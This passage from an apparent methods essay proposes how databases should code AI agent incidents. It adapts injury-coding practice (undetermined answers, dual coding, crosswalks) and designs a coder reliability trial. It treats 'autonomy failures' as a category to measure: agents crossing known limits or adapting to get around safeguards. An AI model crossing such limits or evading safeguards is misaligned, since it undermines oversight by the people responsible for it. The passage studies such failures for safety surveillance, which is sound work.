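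A better approach for most databases is to ask about each cause separately, as the coders for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* did with their failure modes, and to require "yes", "no" or "not known" for each one, so that nobody has to interpret a blank.

However, the totals no longer add up to the number of incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* allows several security codes per record and has 964 codes for 451 records, an average of 2.14 each. Readers can easily mistake such totals for shares. A database that needs a single cause for a chart could derive one by a published rule and still store the separate answers.

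### When the evidence is missing

OIICS presumes that injuries are accidental, which works because most ordinary workplace injuries are. There is no similar basis for a default in coding AI incidents, because nobody knows what share of them are autonomy failures.

Recording "undetermined" is more honest than guessing, but the category becomes useless if too many incidents fall into it. Safe Work Australia lists overuse of "dump codes", or catch-all categories, among the problems that led to the creation of TOOCS. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, the sources for 390 of the 487 records contain nothing about whether a safeguard worked, and the level of access that the agent's tools had is unknown for all 487. Evidence that an agent adapted to get around an obstacle could be nearly as scarce.

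Suppose a database has 1,000 incidents, and coders mark 12 as autonomy failures, 388 as something else and 600 as undetermined. The true share of autonomy failures could be anywhere from 1.2% to 61.2%. Investigators could narrow this range by choosing 50 of the 600 at random and obtaining their logs. If two of the 50 were autonomy failures, the best estimate would be 24 among the 600, with a plausible range of about 7 to 81. The overall share would then be an estimated 3.6%, and probably between 2% and 9%. This range is still wide, but it is much narrower than the first and requires 50 investigations instead of 600.

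The sample has to be random, and companies would have to cooperate on small incidents as well as notorious ones. Coders could also record why an answer is missing, because an incident may become clear later if a company is withholding the log, but probably won't if the log no longer exists.

### Changing codes without breaking the series

Even a small revision to a coding scheme can mislead. Safe Work Australia split code 88, "other harassment", into sexual harassment, which became code 80, and racial harassment, which kept code 88. A plot of code 88 over time will probably show a fall that reflects only the narrower definition. An AI database should therefore retire a number when its meaning changes, as *The Agent Incident Registry* never reassigns a record's identifier.

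When a database has to revise its codebook, coders can apply the old and new versions to the same incidents for a period, which is called dual coding. Suppose that in a year of dual coding, 200 incidents have the old code "software failure". Under the new codebook, 150 of them are machine faults, 20 are autonomy failures and 30 are undetermined. An analyst could then estimate that an earlier year with 160 software failures included about 16 autonomy failures. This assumes that the mix of incidents has not changed, which is doubtful when AI agents have spread so quickly. Coders could test the assumption by applying the new codebook to a random sample from each earlier year.

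A crosswalk is a table that converts one set of codes into another, so nobody has to reread the records. *Using hospitalization data for injury surveillance in agriculture, forestry and fishing* (Scott, Hirabayashi and colleagues, 2021) describes a crosswalk from hospital cause codes to OIICS. Two specialists reviewed all 6,810 hospital codes, and a lead reviewer checked their decisions. The team kept 263 codes that could indicate an injury in farming, forestry or fishing. A program then applied the crosswalk to 38.4 million hospital records from three states and found 9,969 possible cases.

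Only 963 of the 9,969 cases were definite, all in agriculture. The other 9,006 were suspected, because the hospital code did not show whether the patient had been working. For all 1,247 suspected forestry injuries, the crosswalk could not identify the event or the source. A crosswalk from existing AI codes to "autonomy failure" would also produce mostly suspected cases. Labelling them as suspected, as the hospital researchers did, would at least keep them out of the confirmed count.

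The fact-based scheme reduces the need for crosswalks. If a database's maintainers decided that crossing a known limit should count as evidence of a goal, they could apply the revised rule to every record and publish the old and new series side by side. Coders would need to reread the reports only if a field's definition changed. *The Agent Incident Registry* already handles its security codes similarly, with a numbered version of the rules and a stored reason for each assignment.

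Codes also change when evidence arrives late. In one of Safe Work Australia's examples, a used needle pricks a nurse, who later learns that the injury transmitted HIV. The coder changes the code for the nature of the injury but not the one for its mechanism, because the circumstances of the incident are the same. With Mythos 5, the circumstances were also the same in July and September, but Anthropic's understanding of the cause had changed. An AI database should therefore date each verdict and keep the earlier ones. Analysts could then compare incidents from different years using the verdicts that stood after, say, 12 months. Otherwise older incidents would seem to include more autonomy failures simply because investigators had more time to find them.

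### A reliability trial

A trial comparing the four schemes directly would need two sets of incidents. The first would be a random sample of perhaps 200 from an existing database, to show how coders perform on ordinary reports. The second would contain 120 incidents with known causes: 40 autonomy failures, 40 machine faults, and 40 competence or design errors. If one incident in 50 is an autonomy failure, a random sample would need about 2,000 incidents to include 40, more than the AI Incident Database holds.

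Fully investigated cases are scarce. Bouke's search for agent incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 found only 22 that qualified. The organisers could supplement them with staged incidents by giving simulated robots and software agents known rewards and faults and recording what goes wrong. Journalists could then write reports based only on what a bystander would have seen. Staged incidents may be tidier than real ones, so the organisers should report the two groups separately.

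The coders should not have helped write the codebooks. Twelve coders would be randomly assigned, three to each scheme. They would work alone, without seeing each other's answers or the investigators' findings. For the narrative-only scheme, three researchers would each receive the narratives and a definition of autonomy failure, and design their own searches. Language models from different companies could serve as additional coders.

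Each scheme would need two rounds of coding. In the first, coders would see only news reports. In the second, a new group would code the known cases from the full investigation files, with the investigators' conclusions removed. If coders agree in the second round but not the first, the news reports lack evidence. If they disagree even with the files, the codebook is unclear and needs rewriting.

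The organisers should publish how well coders agreed on each field before any discussion, as Jiao and colleagues did, and a table of which answers coders confused, as Telukunta and colleagues did for their layers of control. For each rare answer, readers need to know how many incidents received it from every coder and how many from only some. The organisers should report disagreements between "yes" and "no" separately from those between a definite answer and "not known", because the remedies differ.

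Agreement alone would not show that the codes are correct. When Bouke's third review settled 550 answers about evaluations, 57 of the final answers matched neither of the earlier ones. The trial would therefore compare each scheme's results with the known causes. If coders identified 30 of the 40 autonomy failures, their sensitivity would be 75%, with a plausible range of 60% to 86%. The organisers would also have to report how many incidents coders left undetermined under each scheme, because coders who classified only the ten easiest cases could be right every time.

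Anyone applying results from the enriched set to a real database would need to adjust them first. With a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%, 88% of the incidents that coders flagged as autonomy failures would really be autonomy failures in the set of 120, but only 23% would be in a database where one incident in 50 is an autonomy failure.

The organisers should decide before the trial what results would lead them to drop a field. For example, if coders answered "not known" on adaptation for nearly every news report, that field would belong in investigators' reports rather than in a form for volunteer editors.
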